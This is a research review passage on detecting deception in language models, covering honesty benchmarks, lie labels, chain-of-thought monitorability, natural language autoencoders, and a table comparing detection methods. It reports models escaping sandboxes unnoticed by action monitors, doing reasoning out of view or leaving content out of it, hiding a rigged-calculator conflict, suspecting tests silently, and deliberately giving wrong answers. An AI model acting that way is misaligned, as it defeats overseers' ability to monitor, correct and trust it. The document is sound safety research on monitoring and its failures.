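One scenario in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When told to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always identified itself as a Google model again. A researcher who labels every contradiction a lie may therefore be grouping honest mistakes with fiction.

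Gemini may also have been only obeying its system prompt when it insisted on being Qwen. Smith and colleagues think it wasn't, because the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. But "pretend" also implies that the model can drop the role, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. More generally, persistence in a role is ambiguous evidence, as the two-sentence Voldemort prompt in Personascope showed.

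One reply is to look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) does this with a collection of prompted and trained lies. On many of its datasets, the Apollo probe and the answer-probability classifier had a balanced accuracy close to chance.

This target still requires knowing what the model believes. In one Liars' Bench dataset, the model gets biology questions with a warning that a correct answer would help someone cause harm. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model knows the right one. But when Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plans, which is closer to refusing within a multiple-choice format than to lying.

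Cooney and colleagues had another model check the published labels for Llama 3.3 70B in this dataset. Its output conflicted with the answer listed as correct for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model can be wrong too, but a detector's low score might partly reflect errors in the labels.

A model's answers about itself aren't reliable labels either. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to 4 of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. When asked about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it also reported having each one in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

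Another reply is to use the default assistant's answers as the standard, as von Klinski and colleagues did. This gives clear labels, but it would count a model as lying even if the prompt had changed its belief. A more practical reply is that auditors pursuing the weak hope need to know only whether a detector helps them find harmful behaviour, not whether the model believed what it said.

The problem is probably less serious for settled facts than for identity, since the Darwin prompt hardly moved probe readings of old scientific claims towards "true". But it would be circular to use those readings to certify the labels for testing probes.

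### Will written reasoning remain good evidence?

When a model writes that it is about to lie, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues accept such evidence for current models but warn that future ones may deceive without writing about it. The judge's advantage thus depends on models needing to write to solve hard problems and being unable to fully control what they write.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the second limitation as reassuring. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some had weakened faster than they anticipated. AISI had forecast such a decline in May in *Loss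 of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they could not easily sustain this over tens of thousands of words.

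A monitor that reads only a model's actions also became less effective. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the test used a pre-release version without its safeguards. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

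A model needs very little reasoning to give a false answer while playing a role. In the experiments on instructed lying, Llama-3.1-8B had formed its false answer before it wrote anything. A judge that reads the model's written reasoning may therefore still help detect elaborate schemes but miss a simple denial.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, links the decline in monitorability to how developers build models. Better pre-training and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes. The study predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

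Developers may be able to counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't trained against one. It improved monitorability in three model organisms whose reasoning had become less revealing. In models without this problem, it also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

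### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal check that produces readable text. It uses two networks, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns the activations at one token into a written description, and the reconstructor predicts the original activations from the description alone.

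Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as:

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The networks first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, after which they score about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises their score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic explains that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves.

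The descriptions can still be wrong, because the reward depends on reconstruction and not on whether each claim is true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception and incorrectness at the token where it gave the answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

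The method can reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response in 16 standard tests and looked for descriptions that mentioned being tested. In 10 of the tests, such descriptions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the written reasoning revealed the suspicion more often than the descriptions did, so neither check can replace the other.

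Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description captured something that affects behaviour. They told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often. They caution that its behaviour in this setting was sensitive to small details.

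If the activations of a model playing Darwin were described this way as "Victorian naturalist discussing the aether", the description would show that the network represents the role and the topic, but not whether it represents the aether as real. The choice of layer also matters. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, an autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the network revealed the model's underlying motive, while one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through revealed only specific habits.

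### What each check can detect

The table shows whether each check can identify the five outcomes that "distortion" groups together when a model in role asserts something false. Many entries are inferred from how the checks work, because nobody has run all of them on the same persona. Text-based checks have particular trouble distinguishing the outcomes. Even where probe scores helped predict whether a persona would defend a claim, the link was weak, so we can infer little from the defence about which outcome occurred.

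| | Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Steering and ablation | Natural language autoencoder | Judge of written reasoning | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing moves** | Catches | Finds the truth, but can miss a shift or reversal | Catches an effect on the answer, if there is one | May catch, if the description mentions the falsehood | Finds the truth, if the model writes it down | May find the truth, if the model drops the claim |
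| **Every score shifts** | AUC catches; accuracy confuses with lost information | Misses the shift | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| **The sign reverses** | Catches, but may confuse truth with the expected answer | Misses, unless researchers compare the directions | May catch, if the same push has the opposite effect | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| **The information is lost** | Confuses with information that has moved | Catches only a loss of linear information at that layer and token | Confuses with unused information | Confuses with an incomplete description | Confuses with reasoning that omits the truth | Confuses with a model that stays in role |
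| **The information stays but no longer guides the answer** | Misses | Misses | Catches, unless other directions carry the same information | Misses, unless researchers edit the description and steer | Misses, unless the reasoning shows it | Misses |
| **Access** | Activations | Activations | Activations, and the ability to change them | Activations, and weights to copy | Written reasoning and answers | Answers; also probabilities for the 50-question classifier |
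| **Cost** | Very low once trained | New labelled examples for each role | Many runs, with control directions | For Gemma 3 27B, 1.5 days of training on 16 GPUs; about 500 tokens per description | One call to a strong model per transcript | One or more extra turns; 50 questions for the classifier |
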